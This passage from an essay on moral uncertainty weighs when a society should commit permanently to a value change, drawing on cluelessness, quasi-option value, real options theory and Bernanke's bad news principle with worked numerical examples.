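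In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggests that ethical norms may change more slowly than technology. A society might keep its strong protections for animals, or its lack of regard for them, through a period of explosive technical progress. Improving such norms beforehand could therefore have lasting effects, but Karnofsky is reluctant to make this a priority because he thinks it would be very hard to be confident in any particular goal of this sort. He feels surer that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity, and good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions. The newsletter Future Matters summarised his position as uncertainty about the "sign" of the other interventions.

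Some of Karnofsky's doubt is factual. For example, he is unsure how serious unemployment from AI will be and whether a universal basic income would be easier to introduce now than later. His alternative of relying on good decision-makers also requires moral judgement, and he admits that such people are hard to identify and that it is tempting to overrate those who resemble oneself.

A simple expected-value calculation gives his reluctance only limited support. At 51% confidence, the change in the standard example is worth 200 units, but it would be worth 200,000 if it lasted a million years. Any confidence above 50% looks important if the change lasts long enough, unless there is something wrong with claiming to be 51% confident.

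### When no single probability is justified

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the long-run effects of an action. One is simple cluelessness. For example, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes which children they conceive and so the later course of history. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but refusing might do the same through an exactly matching chain of events. The two possibilities cancel out, so helping her still looks better.

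Complex cluelessness arises when there are some reasons to expect one action to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so Greaves sees no basis for assuming that they cancel out. A permanent ban on genetic enhancement would raise a similar difficulty. The history of eugenics is a reason to support the ban and the diseases it might leave uncured are a reason to oppose it, but there is no agreed way to weigh the two.

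Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) assigns a 50% chance each to the far future being good or bad overall when we are completely ignorant about which it will be. Applied to the standard example, this would give a value of exactly zero, however long the change lasted. Greaves objects that inconclusive arguments for and against a claim do not show that it is 50% likely to be true.

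She explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the arguments support any figure from 40% to 80% for the chance that a change is right. The expected value of the standard example then runs from −2,000 to 6,000 units. This differs from a tie, which a bonus of one unit would break, because even adding 1,000 units gives a range from −1,000 to 7,000, which still includes zero. Extending the change to 10,000 years only widens the original range to −20,000 to 60,000.

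Greaves compares several rules for acting on such a set:

- A liberal rule permits an option unless some alternative does better on every probability in the set. The society may then either adopt the change or refuse it.
- A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative does better on any probability in the set. Adopting and refusing are then both forbidden.
- A third rule makes it indeterminate whether either is permissible.

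She finds the third rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but she leaves open whether a rational person should simply settle on one probability. People face similar doubts when they choose a job or a degree, and most manage to decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions theories of ambiguity aversion that give definite verdicts. A simple version ranks options by their lowest expected value, so it places the status quo, at zero, above the permanent change, at −2,000. This ranking depends on treating the status quo as a safe baseline, which is hard to defend if the proposed change is the abolition of slavery.

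The break-even rule can settle some cases even when we have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The change is worth making if the whole range lies above the break-even confidence, and not worth making if the whole range lies below it. The permanent version of the standard example has a break-even confidence of 50%, so a range of 40% to 80% leaves it undecided. Suppose the society could instead adopt the correctable version, in which it reverses a mistake after 50 years.

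| Option | Expected value at 40% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the change | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt it permanently | −2,000 | 6,000 |
| Adopt it, reversing only mistakes | 3,700 | 7,900 |

The correctable version does better than both alternatives at every probability in the range, so all three rules that Greaves compares would select it, whether the right figure is 45% or 75%.

This result would not hold if the society might also reverse a good change too soon. The correctable version would be worth 900 units at 40% and 2,300 at 80% if a good change lasted only 300 years under it. The correctable version would still beat refusal throughout the range, but the permanent version would beat both at 80%.

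Doubt about the size of the loss is harder to resolve than doubt about its probability. Suppose Harry is between 60% and 95% confident in ordinary morality, and the other theory he considers values humans and animals equally. He should refuse the chicken if he takes that theory to raise animals to the human level, but eat it if he takes the theory to lower humans to the animal level. Narrowing the range of probabilities would not help him until he had decided how to compare the two theories.

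## What learning is worth before an irreversible step

A society that cannot agree on how likely a moral error is, or how bad it would be, can leave things as they are and decide later, when it may know more. Economists have studied the value of such waiting since the 1970s, though their usual example is whether to develop a wilderness rather than whether to change a society's values.

### The wild land problem

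In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a tract of wild land. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Development irreversibly destroys the wilderness, and nobody yet knows how much that wilderness is worth. For example, one of its plants might contain a valuable medicine, and research may show whether it does.

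A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the expected benefits of developing the land now with those of preserving it forever. It leaves out the option of preserving the land for now and deciding again when the research results are in.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the example of a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce perennial corn, but developing the land would have destroyed that chance. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. Being able to learn which is larger before deciding still adds $0.33 billion to the value of preserving the land for now, so immediate development makes sense only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this amount. A planner who ignored the chance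 to learn would develop the land for any current gain, however small.

The extra value cannot be negative, since a planner who learns something can always ignore it. Fisher and Hanemann prove this with Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the uncertain future benefits of development and preservation. On the left, the planner learns both and takes the larger, while on the right the planner has to take whichever is larger on average. This reasoning assumes that nobody else reacts to the information. When others do react and failure is permanent, as in a bank run, more information can do harm, according to *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026).

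### Traeger's rule

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out exactly when waiting beats acting. His model has two periods. Choosing x₁ = 1 means acting in the first period and x₁ = 0 means waiting. The choice in the second period is x₂, but anyone who has already acted is stuck with x₂ = 1. The unknown fact is θ, which becomes clear between the two periods. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second. Acting now is therefore worth

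V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

The value of not acting now depends on what can happen later. Traeger distinguishes three cases, in which n stands for "never", p for "postpone" and l for "learn":

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

In the "never" case, nobody acts in either period. In the "postpone" case, the planner can still act in the second period but has to choose x₂ without knowing θ. In the "learn" case, the planner finds out θ and then chooses the best x₂, so the "max" moves inside the average. Three differences between these values give the terms of the rule:

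- Net present value (NPV) = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from acting now compared with never acting.
- Simple option value (SOV) = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from still being able to act later, even if nobody learns anything.
- Quasi-option value (QOV) = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the further gain from being able to use what one learns.

The last two add up to the full value of waiting, so a planner should act now only if

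NPV > QOV + SOV

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 unit and is equally likely to bring benefits of 4 or nothing. Its net present value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. If the planner postpones the project, its costs and benefits are both multiplied by a discount factor β, which is below 1. Simple option value is then β. Quasi-option value is β/2, because half of the time the planner learns that the project is worthless and avoids its cost, which is now β. Waiting is better if the sum of the two values, 1.5β, is greater than 1, which means β must be above 2/3. A planner who compared net present value with quasi-option value alone would always act at once, since β/2 is always below 1/2.

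Suppose the society in the standard example will learn at year 50 whether the value change is right. The first period lasts 50 years and the second lasts 950.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently now, V(1) | 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Never adopt, Vⁿ(0) | 0 | 0 |
| Wait 50 years without learning, Vᵖ(0) | 0.7 × 9,500 − 0.3 × 9,500 | 3,800 |
| Wait 50 years and learn, Vˡ(0) | 0.7 × 9,500 | 6,650 |

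Net present value is 4,000, simple option value is 3,800 and quasi-option value is 2,850. Waiting is worth the sum of the two option values, 6,650, which is more than the net present value, so the society should wait. The quasi-option value is the expected harm that the lesson prevents, which is a 30% chance of losing 9,500. As in Traeger's example, comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone would lead to the wrong decision, because 4,000 is more than 2,850.

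If a society can wait, a longer-lasting change strengthens the case for waiting, even for a risk-neutral society. Waiting fifty years loses 0.7 × 10 × 50 = 350 units of expected good, however long the change would last. It also avoids 3 units of expected harm for every year the change would have lasted. For a change lasting 1,000 years, that is 3,000 units, so the society should wait. For one lasting only 100 years, it is 300 units, so the society should act at once. The two options are equally good at about 117 years. Acting now can therefore be right even when a step is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never denied this.

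Waiting also avoids some of the difficulty of comparing moral theories. If a mistake would do 30 units of harm a year instead of 10, permanent adoption is no longer worthwhile, but waiting is still worth 6,650, because a society that learns the truth never suffers the harm. Waiting is better than adopting permanently as long as a mistake would do more than about 1.2 units of harm a year, so the society does not need to know the exact figure. The result is this clear-cut only because the lesson in the example settles the question completely.

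Economists also use a third measure, real option value, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised as a way of setting a higher hurdle for irreversible investments. It is the value of the best choice when one can act now or later, minus its value when one can only act now or never. In the standard example it is 6,650 − 4,000 = 2,650. Confusingly, some economists call this kind of figure "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value waiting adds over the better of the two ways of committing now, which is also 2,650 here.

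Under any of these definitions, quasi-option value is part of the value of an alternative, not a penalty to subtract from every permanent change. Comparing permanent adoption at 4,000 with waiting at 6,650 already takes it into account, so also subtracting 2,850 from the permanent change would count it twice. The OECD quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who say that a decision-maker who knows how to compare such strategies has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

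### Delay and reversibility

The society can also adopt the change now in a reversible form, then keep it only if what it learns at year 50 shows that the change is right. This correctable version is worth 6,850 units, 200 more than waiting, because the change brings an expected 4 units a year during the first 50 years.

Delay and reversible adoption both protect the society against 950 years of error, but delay gives up 50 good years if the change is right, while reversible adoption brings 50 bad years if it is wrong. At 70% confidence that the change is right, reversible adoption is better because the good years are more likely. At 40% confidence, delay is better, by 3,800 units to 3,700, though both are far better than permanent adoption.

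The comparison also depends on how much of the damage reversal can repair. If 50 years under a mistaken norm left another 1,000 units of lasting damage, as forced sterilisation might, the expected value of reversible adoption would fall by 300 units to 6,550, below that of waiting. A society might therefore delay the parts of a reform that do permanent harm to people and try out the rest.

Reversible adoption works only if people will give up a mistaken norm after living with it for 50 years. Waiting works only if the society can still make the change later, and waiting is better than permanent adoption only if the chance of that is above about 60%. At 50%, for example, waiting would be worth half of 6,650, or 3,325 units, which is less than permanent adoption is worth. Reversible adoption avoids this risk because it makes the change immediately.

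The society also differs in how it learns. Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn about the land whether or not anyone developed it. Freeman pointed out in 1984 that sometimes people can get the information only by developing the land. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they think research can usually reveal the value of a wilderness without any development.

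It is less obvious which case fits value changes. A country can debate a norm in advance and watch its neighbours try it, but some effects may appear only after a generation has grown up with the norm. If the society in the standard example could learn only by adopting the change, waiting would be worth 3,800 units, slightly less than permanent adoption at 4,000. Reversible adoption would still be worth 6,850.

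A small trial can be nearly as good. Suppose that 1% of the society adopts the change permanently and everyone else watches for 50 years before deciding. If they learn everything they need to know from the trial, the plan is worth 0.01 × 4,000 + 0.99 × 6,650, or about 6,620 units. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the policy depends on how much development is needed to produce the information. A trial in one town might show how a new norm affects schools and courts, but not what happens when a whole country stops questioning it.

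### Uncertainty, irreversibility and learning

Quasi-option value arises only when three conditions hold together. The society must be uncertain, the step must be irreversible, and the society must expect to learn something that could change its decision. To show what happens without each condition, it helps to use a more general version of the formula. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a tax on development that would lead a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. They define it as

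QOV = [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] − [V*ˡ*(1) − V*ᵖ*(1)]

The first bracket is the gain from learning if the society waits. The second is the gain from learning if it acts now. An irreversible step leaves nothing more to decide, so the second gain is zero and Traeger can leave it out.

| Case | Gain from learning if it waits | Gain from learning if it acts now | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 2,850 | 0 | 2,850 |
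| No uncertainty: everyone knows the change is right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No learning: the society is equally unsure at year 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No irreversibility: the society can undo the change at year 50 | 2,850 | 2,850 | 0 |

In the last case, learning is as valuable as ever, but it no longer gives the society a reason to wait, because the society can use what it learns just as well after adopting the change as before.

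Learning also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the society gets a verdict at year 50 that has an 80% chance of being correct, whether the change is right or wrong. A favourable verdict raises its confidence from 70% to about 90%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 37%, so the society adopts the change only after a favourable verdict. Waiting is worth 4,750 units, and quasi-option value falls from 2,850 to 950.

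If the verdict is only 70% reliable, an unfavourable one lowers confidence to 50%. Even then the society has no reason to reject the change, so quasi-option value is zero. Waiting is worth 3,800, less than acting at once. Waiting is better than permanent adoption only if the verdict is more than about 72% reliable. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether later moral judgement will be better informed, which these formulas assume.

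### When the choice is how much to do

So far the society has had to adopt the change completely or not at all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that in such cases the prospect of better information can only discourage an irreversible step. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. But many decisions are about how much to do. For example, a society could apply a new norm in only some institutions. Epstein finds that the prospect of learning does not always favour caution in these decisions.

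Expecting to learn more is sometimes a reason to take a smaller irreversible step now. In one model, a planner can turn any share of a country's farmland into highways but cannot turn the highways back into farms. The more the planner expects to learn before building again, the less farmland the planner should pave over now.

With saving, however, expecting to learn more about future investment returns can lead a person to save either more or less. Money spent now cannot be recovered, which is a reason to keep more until the information arrives. But better information also leads to better investments, so the person can spend more today and still provide for the future. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer. The prospect of learning increases saving if this measure is below 1, reduces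 it if the measure is above 1, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 1.

Epstein's general test depends on how the benefit of a slightly larger first step varies with what the person will later believe. If a graph of that benefit curves upwards (is convex), better information calls for a larger first step, and if it curves downwards (is concave), for a smaller one. If the graph is neither convex nor concave, better information can call for a larger or a smaller step.

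The mathematician Michel De Lara gives a more intuitive condition in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2018). De Lara observes that someone who expects to learn has the same aim as someone who does not, but also wants to keep the coming information useful. If a larger first step makes that information less useful, the person who expects to learn should take a smaller one. An earlier paper, Gilotte and De Lara's *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* (2005), gives a general condition that unifies many separate results in environmental economics.

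In the standard example, suppose that the society permanently adopts the change in a share s of its institutions and waits in the rest. What it learns at year 50 is then worth 2,850 × (1 − s), because it can act on the lesson only in the institutions where it waited. This is a reason to keep the first step small.

The same condition can also weaken the case for precaution when the first step is the precaution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that global warming is dangerous, and that avoiding disaster would then require cutting emissions by a total of 2 units over two periods. Cutting x units in one period costs x², so large cuts are disproportionately expensive. A government that will never learn whether the danger is real, and wants to be safe, should cut 1 unit in each period. If it will find out before the second period, it should cut only 2/3 of a unit now and the other 4/3 later if the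 danger is real. The prospect of learning lowers the first cut by a third, even though past emissions are irreversible.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. His theorem therefore does not settle whether governments should cut emissions more if they expect the science to improve. Many economists had taken the irreversibility effect to mean that governments should. In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph adapted an existing empirical model and found that for most parameter values, the prospect of learning means cutting emissions less now.

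Money spent on cutting emissions is as hard to recover as a stable climate. The OECD points out that waiting avoids a possibly wasted investment but allows warming and its damage to increase. A moral reform can also involve irreversible losses on both sides. A society that delays abolishing slavery can still decide later, but the people who die as slaves in the meantime never get their lives back.

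The irreversibility effect holds only under certain conditions. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) finds that scientific progress calls for earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future is riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. De Lara concludes that only a restricted class of preferences produces the precautionary effect for every kind of information. Learning can even speed up action. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models environmental policy with unpredictable costs and finds that a wider gap between the possible cost trends makes decision-makers willing to act sooner.

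Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think that economists have exaggerated the exceptions to the effect. They argue that several published conditions, including the one from Gollier and colleagues, are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They accept two exceptions: benefit functions with an unusual shape, and the savings problem when people strongly prefer steady spending over time. In their simulations, the second exception comes from this preference rather than from risk aversion.

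By their account, the effect still holds when a decision-maker simply adds up benefits over time, as in the standard example. A society that cared more about giving every generation a decent share than about the total might respond differently to the prospect of learning. It could use some of the expected gains from better decisions later to do more for people now, even if that left its successors with fewer options.

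Keeping more options open does not necessarily make learning more valuable either. In De Lara's *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025), a diner chooses a starter at an unfamiliar restaurant. If the diner can instead choose one dish, either a starter or a dessert, information about the restaurant may become more or less valuable. If the diner chooses both a starter and a dessert, the information never becomes less valuable, because it helps with two separate decisions. In *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026), De Lara proves that one decision problem gives information at least as much value as another in all circumstances only if it amounts to the other problem plus an independent one.

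For instance, suppose that the society in the standard example could choose at year 50 between the original change and a compromise certain to be worth 9,000 units. Without learning, it would choose the compromise. With learning, it would choose the original change if that were right and the compromise otherwise, for an expected value of 0.7 × 9,500 + 0.3 × 9,000 = 9,350. The compromise makes the society much better off, but it reduces the value of learning from 2,850 units to 350, so the society has less to gain from waiting for a final answer.

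### How large the effect is in practice

There is little evidence about the size of quasi-option value, and most of it comes from environmental decisions. The OECD describes three studies with rather different results.

Bulte and colleagues (2002) studied whether Costa Rica should preserve tropical forest or convert it to farmland. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified preserving more of it. But quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value would rise as forests became scarcer. The OECD notes that an earlier study by Albers and colleagues had a similar result, but says there is too little evidence to tell whether the pattern is general.

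In the standard example too, raising the harm of a mistake from 10 units a year to 30 changes the net present value of permanent adoption by 6,000 units, more than twice the quasi-option value of 2,850. It may be more useful to check whether the analysis leaves out people the change would harm before working out how much a society could learn by waiting.

Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect at Clear Lake, an Iowa lake with poor water quality. They surveyed 158 people about how much they would pay for cleaner water. People who commit to paying now get the benefits sooner, but lose the chance to spend another year learning how much the improvement is worth to them. The researchers estimated that the compensation people would want for losing that chance, called the "commitment cost", was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay on average.

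In Sardinia, Strazzera and colleagues (2010) asked residents of an urban area to choose between plans for restoring a nearby coastal wetland. When the researchers told them that more could still be learned about the wetland's scientific and cultural value, residents were willing to pay significantly more for plans that avoided irreversible steps.

The Iowa and Sardinia studies show that ordinary people understand why they shouldn't commit too early, at least when given an explanation in a survey. The studies are weaker evidence about how much a society should give up to avoid committing. Corrigan's sample was small, and both studies relied on what people said they would choose. The Iowa respondents were also learning how much they enjoyed a lake, which another year might well make clearer. A society that waits to find out whether a norm is just may have to wait much longer, and it has no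 comparable way to check the answer.

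## How confident one must be to commit permanently

A society that decides to wait seldom knows how long the wait will be. In the standard example, it learned the truth at year 50 and could still act on it. Without such a date, the society must choose each year between committing and waiting longer, and it may lose its chance to act while it waits. Economists have studied this problem in business investment since about 1980. They usually conclude that a firm should commit only once the investment's prospects reach a certain threshold.

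### Committing uses up the right to wait

Real options theory compares an opportunity to invest with a financial call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. The holder can wait to see whether the share rises before deciding whether to buy. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applies this comparison to firms that can invest now or later but can never get their money back once they do. A firm that invests gives up its option to wait, so it should count the value of that option as part of the cost.

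Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. From next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait.

Being able to wait raises the confidence the firm needs to build now. If it had to build now or never, it should build as long as a price rise was more than 20% likely. Since it can wait, it should build now only if a price rise is more than 88% likely.

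### Dixit and Pindyck's hurdle

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose value keeps changing unpredictably, and Dixit and Pindyck later made the approach widely known. Let V be the value of the project and K the cost of investing. The conventional rule is to invest when V is greater than K. With the option to wait, the firm should invest only when V reaches a higher level, V*:

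V* = b / (b − 1) × K

b = 1/2 − (i − δ)/σ² + √{[(i − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2i/σ²}

Here i is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate δ is the share of the project's value that the firm gives up each year by not yet owning it. For someone considering buying an apartment building, δ is the yearly rent as a share of the building's value.

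The first formula follows from two conditions. While the firm waits, its option is worth A × V^b, where A is a constant. At V*, the option must be worth what the firm would gain by investing, so A × V*^b = V* − K. The two values must also be rising at the same rate there, or the firm could do better by investing at some other point, so b × A × V*^(b−1) = 1. Combining the two equations gives V* − K = V*/b, which rearranges to the hurdle.

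At 20% volatility, the results are:

| Interest and payout rates | b | Hurdle, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| 4% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 22 |
| Approaching zero | Approaching 1 | Grows without limit |

With both rates at 4%, a firm should hold off on a project that costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million. Investing now would gain it $500,000, but the option to wait is worth about $560,000. McDonald and Siegel found that, under "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions, it can be right to wait until a project is worth twice its cost.

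Greater volatility raises the hurdle, to about 2.8 at 30%. A higher payout rate lowers it, to about 1.4 if the payout rate is 8% and the interest rate stays at 4%. None of this depends on risk aversion. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) compares the hurdle to a shop's markup. A firm that sets a higher hurdle gains more when it invests but waits longer, just as a shop that charges more earns more on each sale but sells less.

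### How real option value differs from quasi-option value

Economists have disagreed about whether real option value, which compares "now or later" with "now or never", and quasi-option value are the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are, which would have let environmental economists borrow freely from the larger literature on investment.

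Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in this proof. They divide real option value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement itself. In the standard example, postponing the change by 50 years without learning anything would lose 200 units, which is why real option value (2,650) is 200 less than quasi-option value (2,850).

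Real option value and quasi-option value also differ when a society should act at once. If the change would last only 100 years, committing now is worth 400 units and waiting 50 years to learn the truth is worth 350. Real option value is then zero, because the society would not use the option to wait. Quasi-option value is still 150, because the society would learn something useful if it did wait.

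Traeger considers real option value the simpler guide to a decision, because a positive value always means that one should postpone. Quasi-option value, together with simple option value, shows more clearly what one gains and loses by waiting. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) finds that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. For moral questions, however, it is useful to know how much of the case for waiting depends on learning, because people may reasonably doubt that they will learn much.

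### Why only bad news counts

Before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the economist Ben Bernanke worked out a simple rule for irreversible investments. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, concludes that one should commit now only if

cost of delay > probability that the commitment proves mistaken × expected size of the mistake

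Possible good news does not appear on the right-hand side, a result economists call the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor who waits can still invest when good news arrives, and from then on earns the same as one who invested at the start. Bad news makes a difference because only the investor who waited can avoid the loss.

In the standard example, waiting 50 years loses 200 units but avoids an expected loss of 2,850 from making the wrong change, so the society should wait. Now suppose that the right change would bring a golden age from year 50, worth 100 units a year instead of 10. Committing now would be worth 63,850 units and waiting 66,500. Both options are worth far more than before, but waiting is still better by the same 2,650 units, so the prospect of a wonderful distant future is no reason to hurry.

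This holds only if the society is sure to be able to act later. If waiting might mean losing the possible good, the size of that good matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the society will be unable to act at year 50. Waiting for the golden age is then worth 59,850 units, and the society should commit now. In the original example, the same risk reduces the value of waiting only to 5,985 units, still well above the 4,000 from committing.

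A commitment can also be a mistake in Bernanke's sense without doing any harm. In one of his examples, energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will survive. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which are better if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which are better if it survives. Both kinds always make a profit and unspent money earns nothing, yet even risk-neutral investors may build neither for a while. A society choosing between two permanent reforms could likewise have reason to wait, even if it were certain that both were improvements, because adopting one could permanently rule out the better one.

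### Where the investment model fails for moral questions

The model behind the hurdle differs from a moral decision in several ways, so the hurdle doesn't translate directly into a moral rule, such as that the expected gain from a permanent change should be at least twice the loss.

The standard model cannot represent a moral sign error, because the project's value moves by percentages and so can shrink towards zero but never become negative. The most a firm can lose is the price it paid. A mistaken value change is itself harmful, year after year, and that harm may be much larger than whatever was spent to bring it about. Treating the harm as the cost K would not solve the problem, because a firm pays K even when its investment succeeds.

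The uncertainty also differs, because a firm in the model always knows what its project is worth today and is unsure only about the future, while a society considering a value change may not know whether the change would be good even today. Economists could use a price process that can fall below zero, but that would still describe a changing value, and people with moral doubts are often trying to discover something that stays the same. The 20% volatility in the formula has no obvious moral counterpart.

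Discounting causes the most serious difficulty. The payout rate equals the discount rate minus the rate at which the project's value is expected to grow. If a society gives future benefits full weight and expects no growth, the payout rate is zero and the hurdle is infinite. Pindyck notes that a firm in this position would never invest, however valuable the project. When benefits last forever and count equally whenever they come, waiting another year loses nothing, and this is true every year.

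The standard example avoids this result because it ends after 1,000 years. A right change adds 10 units a year out of a total of 10,000, or roughly a 0.1% payout rate. With no interest and 20% volatility, the hurdle would be finite, at 21 times the cost. But it is hard to see why a volatility figure taken from business should determine whether to make a moral reform permanent.

A firm can often infer a suitable discount rate for a project from the prices of traded assets that carry the same risks. Pindyck says that where no such assets exist, no theory gives the correct rate without strong assumptions about the preferences of investors or managers. No traded asset carries the risk of being wrong about whether a norm is just, so market prices can't supply a discount rate for the decision to adopt one permanently.

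### A threshold for moral commitments

A rule for moral commitments can keep Bernanke's comparison between the loss from delay and the expected loss from a mistake, but leave out the price process. The rule below is only an illustration and does not come from the economic literature. Suppose a society has a constant rate r per year of learning for certain whether a change is right, and a constant rate w of losing, without warning, the chance to make it. As in the break-even rule, p is the probability of being right, G the total gain and L the total loss. The change would last so long that a few decades of delay would hardly affect G or L.

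Committing now is worth pG − (1 − p)L. If the society waits, either the truth arrives first or the chance disappears first. The probability that the truth comes first is r / (r + w). The society then makes the change only if it is right, so waiting is worth

p × G × r / (r + w)

Committing is better if its value is greater than this, which means that

pG × w / (r + w) > (1 − p)L

The left side is the good the society can expect to lose by missing its chance. The right side is the harm it can expect from committing to a mistake. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G and rearranging gives the threshold:

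p / (1 − p) > (L / G) × (r + w) / w

In the standard example, the odds of being right are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and committing now is worth 4,000 units.

| Truth arrives at rate r | Chance disappears at rate w | Odds needed to commit | Confidence needed | Value of waiting | Better choice at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 50% | 0 | Commit |
| 1% | 1% | 2 | 67% | 3,500 | Commit |
| 2% | 1% | 3 | 75% | 4,667 | Wait |
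| 2% | 0.1% | 21 | 95% | 6,667 | Wait |

If nobody will ever learn the truth, the rule is the same as the break-even rule for a permanent change, and moral doubt gives no reason to wait. Bernanke similarly notes that uncertainty unlikely to shrink soon does not affect investment. If the chance to act can never disappear, the society should commit only when it is certain. That is reasonable here because the society is sure to learn the truth and, by assumption, loses nothing by waiting.

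The decision is very sensitive to the two rates. With w at 1%, a society should wait if it expects to learn the truth in 50 years on average, but commit if it expects to take 100. Nobody can estimate the pace of moral learning that precisely, so the rule is most useful when one rate is clearly much larger than the other.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the society would know that its chance to commit was about to disappear. With a warning, it could wait until the last moment and then commit based on whatever confidence it had. If both rates are 1%, a warning would raise the value of waiting from 3,500 units to 5,500, and the society should wait after all. A treaty conference with a fixed closing date is therefore less of a reason to commit early than a political majority that might collapse at any time.

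Two equally confident people may need to act differently if one is more likely to change her mind. Bernanke describes an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good result. Each new observation adds a marble. If 7 of 10 marbles are white, one more marble moves the estimate from 70% to about 73% or 64%, but if 700 of 1,000 are white, one more hardly changes it. In his model, the investor with 1,000 marbles commits more money than the one with 10, even though both begin at 70%.

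A society that is 70% confident after a few years of debate has more to gain by waiting than one that is equally confident after centuries of it. But the number of arguments is a poor guide to how much a society would gain by waiting if they all come from people who share the same prejudices.

### What waiting costs

Arguments for keeping options open often assume that one can take the same action later. Aird objects that this, too, is a matter of degree. Delay often reduces the benefits of a good action gradually, and sometimes it means missing the opportunity altogether. For example, campaigners who postpone building up a field of research lose years of work and may be too late to influence a key policy decision.

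A risk-neutral society needs the same confidence to commit permanently whether delay gradually reduces the stakes or risks ending the opportunity suddenly. If the gains and losses from a long-lasting change both shrink by 1% for each year of delay, waiting is worth as much as if there were a 1% chance each year of losing the opportunity entirely.

Aird adds that delay can be better only if people will be better informed later or if the action itself will become more beneficial. He thinks people usually will be better informed, though how much better varies widely, and that more often than not the action probably won't become more beneficial. For instance, a norm might do more good once the public is ready for it, but its supporters may lose influence while they wait.

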